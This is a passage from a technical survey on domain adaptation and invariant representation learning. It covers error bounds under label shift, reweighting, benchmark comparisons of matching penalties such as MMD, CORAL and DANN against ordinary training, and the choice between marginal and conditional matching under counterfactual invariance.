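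*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general result that when predictions have the same distribution in two groups, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their label rates. The paper studies demographic groups, but the proof applies to any two groups, including domains. When label rates differ, a representation that allows perfect accuracy in both domains cannot erase the domain, because the label is a clue to the domain, just as the type of bird is a clue to the background in Waterbirds.

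Zhao and colleagues derived a related bound that also covers approximate matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d(labels) − d(representations))²

d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representations. With rates of 0.5 and 0.9 and an exact match, it gives 0.07, much less than the 0.4 from the elementary bound. Its advantage is that it uses the divergence that adversarial domain classifiers estimate. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of labels.

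Experiments on digit images fit the theory. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN, the adversarial method described earlier, to transfer between digit datasets with different label rates. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The datasets also differ in appearance, so the decline could have other causes.

Johansson and colleagues controlled the label rates more tightly by keeping the standard MNIST digits as the source and removing more and more digit classes from the target. Ordinary training should do well because the source contains everything in the target, yet DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed classes. When they refitted only the final layer with target labels, the model did almost as well as one trained fully on the target. The representation had kept the information about the digits, but the final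 layer trained on the source could not use it correctly for the target.

### Support and invertibility

Johansson and colleagues also argue that matching often demands more than transfer requires. They assume covariate shift, meaning that a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains, though its frequency may differ. The learner then needs the source to cover the target's support, the set of inputs that can occur there, but not to match its frequencies. If the target has more waterbirds than the source but the same kinds of photograph, the learner can weight each source photograph by the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. This importance weighting corrects the mismatch without changing the representation.

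Distances such as MMD do not distinguish between a target that covers the same regions as the source at different frequencies and one that includes regions the source lacks. Johansson and colleagues compared a problem where the source covers the whole target with one where it covers only part. MMD with a Gaussian kernel was smaller for the second, although only the first guarantees that the correct labels can be learned. Their alternative measure, which counts only the excess of target over source in regions where the source is sparse, was 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

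Their other objection is that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for φ(X) if φ is not invertible. A representation is invertible if no two inputs share a vector. Suppose φ maps photographs of distant gulls and distant warblers to the same vector. If the source has three such gulls for every warbler and the target has three warblers for every gull, a photograph with that vector shows a waterbird with probability 75% in the source and 25% in the target. An invertible φ would avoid this problem, but it could not make the domains overlap more than they already do.

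Johansson and colleagues therefore bound the target error by a weighted source error, a term for missing support and a term for the information lost in φ. Measuring the last term requires target labels, as does measuring the best joint error it replaces. They suggest adding a loss for reconstructing the input from φ, which should discourage φ from mapping different inputs to the same representation.

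Coverage is also a demanding requirement. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space gets larger. Transfer can also work without coverage. Johansson and colleagues point to MNIST-M, which overlays digits on random colour photographs, so none of its images could occur in MNIST. Models in earlier work nevertheless classified more than 55% of MNIST-M digits correctly after training on MNIST alone, and more than 80% when training also included unlabelled MNIST-M images. Evidently, some representation exists in which the two domains look alike and the labels agree.

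### Generalised label shift and reweighting

Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace the requirement of equal distributions with a weaker one. A representation satisfies generalised label shift if

P(φ(X) | Y = y) is the same in source and target, for every label y

The features passed to the final layer must have the same distribution in both domains for waterbirds, and likewise for landbirds, but one domain may have more waterbirds. Unlike marginal matching, this condition allows a perfect classifier when label rates differ. When it holds, the source and target error rates sum to at most twice the highest source error rate on any single label, which can be estimated from source data alone.

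The target has no labels, so training cannot compare the domains label by label. It can reweight the source instead. Each source example with label y receives the weight

w(y) = target frequency of y / source frequency of y

If label 1 makes up 50% of the source data and 90% of the target data, source examples with label 1 get a weight of 1.8 and those with label 0 get 0.2. If generalised label shift holds, the reweighted source representation has the same distribution as the target representation, so the penalty compares these two distributions. The classification loss also uses the weights.

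The classifier's own mistakes provide an estimate of the weights. Suppose it is right on 90% of each label in the source. In the target it predicts label 1 for 82% of examples. Splitting the source into correct and mistaken predictions gives two equations:

0.45 w(1) + 0.05 w(0) = 0.82

0.05 w(1) + 0.45 w(0) = 0.18

The coefficients are the frequencies of each combination of prediction and true label in the source. The solution gives the correct weights, w(1) = 1.8 and w(0) = 0.2. With finite samples, Tachet des Combes and colleagues fit the weights by constrained least squares, because solving the equations directly is unstable. Adding the weights improved three existing adaptation methods, especially when the label rates differed greatly.

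Reweighting does not fully fix the problem, because matching the reweighted distributions is necessary but not sufficient for generalised label shift. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, both labels have frequency 0.5 in both domains, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The estimated weights are also 1, so the failure cannot be detected from them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a match is sufficient if each label's examples occupy a separate region of the representation space and those regions are the same in both domains. However, only target labels could confirm that a target example is in the right region.

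### What later work adds

Luo and Ren (2024) show in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that combining marginal and conditional matching does not help when label rates differ between domains, because a representation that satisfies both loses information about the label. For example, suppose label 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the remaining examples have label 0. Let A and B be the distributions of φ(X) for labels 1 and 0, which conditional matching makes the same in both domains. The distribution of φ(X) is then 0.5A + 0.5B in the source and 0.9A + 0.1B in the target. Marginal matching requires these to be equal, which is true only if A = B, and then φ does not distinguish the labels.

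They also prove that conditional matching alone is insufficient when the labels overlap in the representation. Suppose φ is N(0,1) for label 0 and N(1,1) for label 1 in both domains, as in the earlier probe example. If the two labels are equally common in the source, the best cutoff there is 0.5, but it classifies only 69% of examples correctly in a target where 90% have label 1. A cutoff of about −1.7 would classify 90% correctly, and training the final layer on correctly reweighted source data would find it. Conditional matching and correct weights together make the joint distribution of representation and label the same in both domains.

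This requires both the correct weights and a φ that matches the domains within each label. Wu and colleagues add that nobody knows how to make the algorithms for generalised label shift reliably find the right features. Their solution uses several labelled source domains to look for features whose distribution within each label is the same in all of them, and assumes that this will also hold in the target. More varied sources make the assumption more plausible, but may also force the model to discard features that would be useful in the target.

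A classifier built on such features can help detect failures in other classifiers. If it is wrong on 10% of target examples and another classifier disagrees with it on 60%, the other must be wrong on at least 50%. Wu and colleagues use this kind of comparison to put a lower bound on the target error of marginal matching without using target labels. They also make label-flipping less likely by adding the invariant features to the representation that marginal matching compares.

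Which distribution to match also depends on how the data arise. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the distribution of features within each label may stay stable while label rates change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that any method built on a single fixed constraint fails under some shifts, and proposes using the data to choose whether to constrain P(φ(X)), P(φ(X) | Y) or P(Y | φ(X)). *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) observes that label rates and the appearance of examples within each label often change together.

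### Consequences for spurious features

Domain matching acts on whatever varies between domains. Whether a feature varies is a separate question from whether it is spurious.

A representation that records only the background can have the same distribution in both domains, as in the earlier case of two websites with the same mix of photographs. The penalty is then zero at any λ. Reweighting does not help either, because the label rates are equal and every weight is 1.

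Matching works best in the opposite case, when a nuisance feature, such as the photographic background in MNIST-M, varies across domains but the label rates do not. But useful features often vary too. According to *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), suppressing domain-specific variation can distort the structure of useful features.

Marginal matching can penalise a stable feature almost as much as a spurious one when the two are closely correlated. Suppose that 20% of photographs on one bird website and 80% on a second have water backgrounds. On both sites, 95% of birds over water and 5% of birds over land are waterbirds. Waterbirds then make up 23% of the first site and 77% of the second. A representation that records only the background, the spurious feature, differs between the sites by 60 percentage points, and one that records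 only the type of bird, the stable feature, differs by 54. If a representation matched exactly across the sites, the error rates of any classifier built on it would sum to at least 0.54.

With the first site as the source and the correct label weights, the bird no longer differs between the sites but the background still differs by 16 points, so the penalty would act on the background alone. But the weights have to be estimated from the classifier's predictions. If the classifier relies entirely on the background, it predicts "waterbird" for 80% of the second site, and solving the equations gives an estimated waterbird share of 97% instead of the true 77%. With those weights, the background-only representation matches exactly across the sites and its penalty falls to zero.

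## Have domain-matching methods beaten ordinary training on benchmarks?

Domain-matching methods have rarely beaten ordinary training on benchmarks, and only by small margins. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training data and ignores which domain each example came from. In the largest controlled comparisons, matching penalties score about the same as ordinary training, and sometimes much lower.

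Many of these comparisons test domain generalisation, which is harder than domain adaptation. The learner has labelled examples from several domains but no examples, labelled or unlabelled, from the test domain. The penalty compares the training domains, in the hope that whatever is constant across them will also be constant in a new one.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, because earlier studies had used different networks and tuning rules, which made their results hard to compare. For each dataset, they trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. Each method used the same network (ResNet-50, or a smaller one for the digit datasets), the same image augmentations and 20 random hyperparameter settings. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks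 in total.

The table gives accuracy on hidden domains in percent, with standard errors over the three runs. C-DANN is a version of DANN that matches the domains separately within each label. These results use the hyperparameters that did best on held-out examples from the training domains.

| Dataset (domains) | Ordinary | MMD | CORAL | DANN | C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (3) | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 51.9 ± 0.1 |
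| Rotated MNIST (6) | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS (4) | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 76.7 ± 0.9 | 77.7 ± 0.5 | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |
| PACS (4) | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 85.0 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 1.5 |
| Office-Home (4) | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 67.7 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 65.6 ± 0.5 |
| Terra Incognita (4) | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 46.4 ± 0.8 | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
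| DomainNet (6) | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 39.4 ± 0.8 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 38.4 ± 0.0 | 38.9 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 66.1 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried two other selection rules. In one, they held out each training domain in turn and picked the settings that did best on the held-out domains. In the other, an oracle, they picked settings using labels from the test domain. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average under any of the three rules.

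Even these small differences are unstable. In a later set of DomainBed results, which *SelfReg* (2021) reprints, MMD scores only 23.4% on DomainNet, with a standard error of 9.5, and its overall average drops to 63.3%. An error that large suggests some runs failed almost completely. CORAL does better in the later results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages of 64.6% for CORAL and 63.3% for ordinary training on the five datasets that don't use MNIST digits. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds don't reproduce the published results, because they lead to different hyperparameter settings.

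### The planted shortcut in Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset designed to have a shortcut that reverses between domains. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Because of label noise, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit also has one of two colours, and the colour agrees with the label on 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

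When the third domain is hidden, colour predicts the training labels with 85% accuracy. A classifier therefore does best in training by using colour, but then scores about 10% on the test. When either of the other domains is hidden, colour relates to the labels differently in the two training domains, and a classifier that uses shape can reach about 75%. These three scores average 53%, close to the 52% that every method in the table scored. This suggests that none of the penalties stopped the model from using colour.

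Marginal matching doesn't penalise the use of colour, because both colours are equally common in all three domains. Conditional matching can penalise it slightly, because colour agrees with the label 10 percentage points more often in the first domain than in the second, but C-DANN did no better.

The selection rule would also reject a model that had dropped the colour shortcut, because on held-out images from the first two domains, a model that uses only shape scores 75% and one that uses colour scores 85%.

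With oracle selection, scores on Colored MNIST rose to 63.4% for MMD, 62.0% for C-DANN and 58.5% for ordinary training. MMD's score does not prove that its models used shape, because a model that guesses at random in the reversed domain gets 50% there instead of 10%, which alone raises the average to 67%. Colored MNIST also accounts for MMD's entire lead in the overall oracle averages (69.4% against 68.9%). On the other six datasets combined, MMD was slightly behind.

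### WILDS, with and without target data

DomainBed relies heavily on artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries or wildlife cameras. It chooses hyperparameters using labelled examples from validation domains separate from the training and test domains. In its experiments, CORAL compares the training domains with each other and uses no target data.

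*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. For five of the six datasets below, these examples came from the target domain, so CORAL and DANN could compare the source with the target itself. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from other cameras. The table gives test performance with standard deviations over repeated runs. Higher is better, but the metric differs between rows.

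| Dataset (labelled domains) | Ordinary, 2020 | CORAL, 2020 | Ordinary, 2021 | CORAL, 2021 | DANN, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species (323 cameras) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 27.9 ± 0.4 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Camelyon17: tumours (5 hospitals) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 68.4 ± 9.2 |
| FMoW: land use (16 years, 5 regions) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 34.6 ± 1.7 |
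| PovertyMap: wealth (23 countries) | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecules (120,084 scaffolds) | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 17.9 ± 0.5 | 28.3 ± 0.1 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 20.4 ± 0.8 |
| Amazon: review ratings (3,920 reviewers) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |

Both penalties, when used with unlabelled data, scored below ordinary training on all six datasets, although several of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The gaps were clearest on the wealth and molecule datasets.

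CORAL's one large gain in the original study was on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments about different demographic groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 65.6%. But *WILDS* attributes the gain to the implementation rather than the penalty, because the implementation showed the model more examples from the minority group.

A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain DANN's poor results. Sagawa and colleagues also tested their code on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches, where DANN beat ordinary training, though CORAL did not. The unlabelled data were also useful on Camelyon17, where a network pre-trained on the unlabelled images with SwAV, a self-supervised method, reached 91.4%.

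Augmentation also helped, raising the accuracy of ordinary training on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. It included random colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a form of feature removal. Unlike a matching penalty, it requires someone to decide in advance which features should not matter.

### Larger pretrained models

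Recent results do not rank the methods consistently either. On a four-domain image task, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reports 78.6% for ordinary training, 79.6% for CORAL, 79.3% for MMD and 75.2% for DANN. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL on two DomainBed datasets. CORAL scored about the same as ordinary training on Office-Home (67.3% against 67.1%), but worse on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita (41.6% against 49.0%). Earlier published figures had put CORAL ahead on both datasets.

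Changing the pretrained network has a much larger effect than adding a matching penalty. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier on features from a large CLIP model, trained on web images and captions, averages 98.6% on PACS. In DomainBed, ordinary training with ResNet-50 scored 85.7%, and CORAL added only 0.3 points. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that CLIP averages 70.3% on the five DomainBed datasets that do not use MNIST digits without any training on them, and 74.3% after ordinary training. Ordinary training in DomainBed averaged about 64% on the same five. These studies differ in more than the network, so the gaps are only a rough measure of what pretraining contributes.

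Part of this gain arises because the test domains are no longer new to the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on web images from a single domain, either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings. These models' performance on other domains fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller photograph collection. The coverage of CLIP's training data also has limits. On Terra Incognita, a CLIP model without further training scores only 34.4%, according to *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), while ResNet-50 reached 47.2% in DomainBed with ordinary training.

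The same paper finds that when the pretrained network is strong, specialised methods often lose almost all of their lead over a plain linear classifier or fall behind it. Its examples, MIRO and RISE, are not matching penalties, so this is only indirect evidence about MMD or CORAL. Matching may also be riskier with such networks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing a pretrained model's representations to be the same in every domain could make it forget useful features it learned from varied data.

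### Medical images at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence for removing a particular attribute. The team trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex) and six training methods. Two of the methods, DANN and a label-conditional version of it, penalised differences between demographic groups within the Boston data. Training used no data from other hospitals.

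They then trained logistic-regression probes on the frozen representations. After ordinary training, the probes could recover all four attributes. Models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases that the paper highlights. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. DANN could close this gap on Boston data with little loss of overall diagnostic performance. But in predicting whether an X-ray was free of disease, models with smaller error gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration.

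Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five X-ray collections from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Overall performance in Boston predicted overall performance at the new sites, but fairness often did not carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive.

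One reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can affect groups unequally. Yang and colleagues describe a model moved in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. It had almost no gap between the sexes at Stanford, but in Boston the rate at which it classified ill patients as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Reducing demographic information in the representation still seemed to help. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and demographic attribute, choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to fairer results than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. DANN had the smallest average increase in the fairness gap over an oracle that picked the fairest model at each new site.

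The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported P-value suggests. That value, about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training, is too small to come from a rank test on 42 results. The test evidently treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. Even the 42 combinations are not independent, because they share models and datasets. The study supports using probes to help choose a model, but linear probes cannot establish that an attribute was erased, and nobody edited the X-rays to test whether the models still used it.

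### What average accuracy can hide

DomainBed and WILDS measure accuracy on new domains, where many things change at once. Suppose a penalty stops a wildlife classifier from relying on vegetation, which raises accuracy by three points, but also blurs the difference between similar species, which lowers it by three. Accuracy stays the same even though the penalty removed a spurious feature. Neither a null result nor a gain therefore proves whether a given shortcut survived, as CivilComments illustrates.

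Most of these datasets were not designed to test whether models rely on shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with built-in spurious correlations with the label. In FMoW, the test images come from later years, but the associations in the training data do not reverse. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that in domain generalisation, features such as drawing style usually identify the domain without predicting the class. A model gains little by relying on such features, whereas the background in Waterbirds does help it predict the class.

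*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) ran a more direct test by adding spurious correlations to clinical data and reversing them at test time. Methods designed to generalize to new domains beat ordinary training significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

### Model selection and mismatched penalties

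Matching methods might score higher on benchmarks if they were tuned better. On Colored MNIST, for example, validation on the training domains favours the shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and they see the roughly two-point gain under oracle selection as a sign of possible headroom. But ordinary training gained just as much from the oracle, so better selection alone might not change the ranking.

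*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a selection rule that needs no target labels. It estimates target error by importance weighting, using weights computed from the representations instead of the raw inputs. Matching brings the two domains' representations closer, which makes the weights less variable. However, the rule can fail in the same way as the penalty. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the rule would estimate an error of zero even though the classifier is wrong on every target example.

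Another reply, and a fair one for the original results, is that the benchmarks use penalties for the wrong purpose. *WILDS* notes that CORAL was designed for adaptation, where unlabelled target data are available. But CORAL also fell short in the extension, which supplied such data for most of the datasets.

The training domains may also be too alike. In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) consider pictures of cows and camels in which cows always stand in green fields and camels in deserts. If this holds in every training domain, comparing the domains cannot reveal that the background is spurious. They propose an extra loss that makes representations less variable within each label, on the assumption that spurious features vary more than stable ones. The assumption is doubtful for Colored MNIST,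 where colour has only two values and varies much less than handwriting.

Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, argue for a softer penalty. Their method forms two batches, each mixing all the domains in random proportions, and penalises the distance between them instead of comparing every pair of domains. They report that this significantly improves existing models. With only two domains, the distance between the mixtures is the distance between the domains multiplied by the difference between the mixtures' shares of either domain, so the method acts much like using a smaller penalty weight λ.

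Their artificial test shows how damaging a large λ can be. The data have three features: one depends on the label, one on the domain and one on both. At the highest λ, a probe for the domain was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but a probe for the label was right only 54.2% of the time. Chevalley and colleagues attribute this loss to enforcing invariance when label and domain are strongly correlated. But in their equations, label and domain are independent. A representation that kept only the first feature would reveal nothing about the domain and still allow 69% accuracy on the label, so the penalty removed more label information than invariance required.

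## Should all examples be matched, or only examples with the same label?

Whether to match all examples or only those with the same label depends on how the label and the attribute became associated. Marginal matching compares all photographs with water backgrounds to all those with land backgrounds, while conditional matching makes this comparison separately for waterbirds and landbirds. When bird and background are correlated, a useful representation can rarely satisfy both kinds of matching, and training with the wrong penalty can make a model depend more on the background.

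### When bird and background agree 90% of the time

Suppose half of the training photographs show waterbirds, half have water backgrounds, and bird and background agree in 90% of them. The bird and background are both easy to see, so a model could classify every photograph correctly.

Marginal matching requires the model to predict "waterbird" equally often over water and over land, but waterbirds make up 90% of the photographs over water and only 10% of those over land. As with domains whose label rates differ, the error rates on the two backgrounds must then sum to at least the difference, 0.8. Each background accounts for half of the photographs, so the overall error is at least 40% and accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

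One model that reaches 60% behaves like this:

| Photograph | Share of data | Predicts "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 45% | 56% of the time |
| Landbird over water | 5% | never |
| Waterbird over land | 5% | always |
| Landbird over land | 45% | 44% of the time |

The classifier predicts "waterbird" for half of the photographs over each background, so its predictions match across backgrounds. But it correctly identifies every waterbird over land and only 56% of those over water. Water now counts as evidence against a waterbird, which cancels the correlation in the training data.

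A model that ignores the background cannot do this. Suppose it predicts "waterbird" for a fraction a of waterbirds and b of landbirds on either background. It then predicts "waterbird" for 0.9a + 0.1b of the images over water and 0.1a + 0.9b of those over land. These rates are equal only if a = b, in which case the predictions are unrelated to the bird and 50% accurate. Any model that reaches the cap must therefore use the background. Its accuracy also depends on how often bird and background agree. For the model in the table, accuracy rises from 60% to 78% when the backgrounds are balanced, and to 96% when they agree with the bird only 10% of the time.

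Conditional matching allows 100% accuracy. If a representation records only the type of bird, its distribution for waterbirds is the same on water and land backgrounds, and likewise for landbirds. On the training mix, however, a probe can still predict the background from the type of bird with 90% accuracy.

### What counterfactual invariance implies

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out which kind of matching suits which data. They start from the model they want, one whose predictions do not use the attribute at all. Let X(z) be the input that would have existed if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

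f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all attribute values z and z′

apart from a set of cases with probability zero. Ordinary data never contain the same review written about two different genres, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive what must hold in ordinary data if the condition is true.

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the attribute does not influence. How that part varies with the attribute in the data depends on the direction of cause and effect.

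In an anti-causal problem, such as the bird example, the label causes the input. Another example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the attribute. The reviewer's opinion and the film's genre both shape the text. Suppose fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. Reviews of romantic comedies then contain more praise, so a model that relies only on praise predicts high ratings for them more often. But among reviews with the same rating, the amount of praise doesn't depend on genre, so the distribution of predictions is the same for both genres.

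In a causal problem, the input causes the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text influences the votes. Let the attribute be the review's sentiment, and suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more often. Product type is then a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the label. If writing quality is unrelated to sentiment, a model that uses only writing quality has the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews, so marginal matching is correct. Some reviews get many votes because they are well written and others because they are about books, and book reviews are more often positive. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are therefore better written on average, so conditional matching would penalise this model.

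Selection reverses this conclusion. Suppose a website deletes most reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. The remaining negative reviews are better written overall than the positive ones, but not when compared with equally helpful positive reviews. Conditional matching is now correct if the association is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text gives no further information about the label once we know the sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment does not influence.

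| Direction | Source of the association | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding, selection or both | Predictions match within each label |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | Predictions match overall |
| Input causes label | Selection only, purely spurious | Predictions match within each label |

If the input causes the label and the data involve both confounding and selection, the theorem gives neither condition.

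For a binary label and attribute, the marginal penalty is a single MMD between the two attribute groups, and the conditional penalty is the sum of two such MMDs, one for each label. Veitch and colleagues apply both penalties to the model's predictions instead of φ(X), so a model can satisfy them while its representation still contains the attribute. Researchers have since used the same two penalties in reward models for language models.

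The theorem also assumes that the part of the input the attribute doesn't affect has no other link to the attribute. If product type influences both sentiment and topic, topic and sentiment are correlated even though neither causes the other. The marginal penalty would then discourage the model from using topic, even though an invariant predictor can use it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

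### Why matching does not prove invariance

The theorem shows that an invariant predictor must satisfy the matching condition. But a predictor that satisfies the condition need not be invariant, because invariance is a requirement on each example and the condition only compares groups. For instance, the classifier described earlier mistakes a few gulls over water and equally many ducks over land for landbirds. Its predictions are matched within each label, but it is not invariant. A predictor can also satisfy the condition without being invariant if an unrecorded factor influences both the attribute and the input, because that factor's effect on the predictions can cancel the attribute's effect in the data.

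*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) measures how large this gap can be. With a binary prediction and a binary attribute, each example follows one of four patterns: the prediction is always 0, always 1, equal to the attribute, or the opposite of the attribute. The data show how often each prediction occurs at each attribute value, which is not enough to work out how common each pattern is.

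Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of waterbirds over water and 10% of waterbirds over land. If it would misclassify the same birds on both backgrounds, changing the background never changes a prediction, but if the two groups of misclassified birds don't overlap, it changes 20% of predictions. Both cases produce identical data. With error rates of 50%, the share of predictions that change could be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits this share.

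As the 10% case suggests, accuracy limits how often changing the attribute can change a prediction, which matching distributions alone does not. When a prediction changes but the true label does not, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. So if a classifier's error rate is at most e in every combination of label and attribute, changing the attribute can change at most a fraction 2e of its predictions, assuming that edited examples resemble real ones with the same label and the new attribute. For example, worst-group accuracy of 95% would limit changes to 10% of predictions.

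Fawkes and Evans also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every input variable, only constant functions are invariant. The result applies to models with arbitrary probabilities, in which changing the background could also alter the bird. Waterbirds is an exception because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so a new background changes many pixels but leaves the bird intact. Text may have no such intact part, since a change of genre could alter wording throughout a review.

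*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) proves a result that is compatible with this, though it seems to contradict it. If predictions are independent of the attribute within each label, the model is "causally stable", provided that the recorded attributes cover every unwanted link between input and label. Causal stability concerns the probabilities of predictions, averaged over many examples. The classifier that confuses gulls and ducks is causally stable because its errors balance out.

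### Robustness is easier to guarantee

Conditional matching can guarantee robustness even when it does not guarantee invariance. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a short proof for problems in which the label and the attribute both influence the input. A model's average loss is

sum over labels y and attribute values z of P(y) × P(z | y) × average loss for y and z

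If predictions have the same distribution at every z within a label, the average loss for that label is also the same at every z. Changing P(z | y), the mix of backgrounds for each type of bird, then leaves the overall average loss unchanged. The proof assumes that label frequencies stay fixed and that photographs of each combination of bird and background have the same distribution in the new data.

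The loss is guaranteed to stay constant, but it can still be high. For example, a classifier that gives every photograph the same score meets this guarantee. Makar and D'Amour therefore also identify the best predictor whose loss is constant in this sense. This predictor uses only the features through which the label influences the input, and it satisfies conditional matching. This second result requires those features to be recoverable from the input regardless of the attribute. Makar and D'Amour say this fails for electrocardiograms, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

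Veitch and colleagues prove a related result about invariant predictors. Under assumptions that hold in every anti-causal problem, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor in any domain with the same causal structure and label frequencies. A predictor that uses the attribute may still be better in all of those domains. For example, suppose the only input is a light that is on only when the label and the attribute are both 1. An invariant predictor must ignore the light, so with balanced labels it is right half the time. If the label and attribute are also independent, predicting 1 when the light is on and 0 otherwise is right 75% of the time.

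### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with each penalty at a range of weights λ.

The first experiment used an artificial attribute that could be changed exactly. The texts were the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of Amazon reviews for clothing, shoes and jewellery, and the label was whether the review gave at least four stars. The attribute was a random bit, recorded in the text by adding "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to common words such as "the". The reviews were then resampled so that label and attribute agreed 30% of the time. Because the reviewer's rating shapes the text, conditional matching is the appropriate choice under the theorem.

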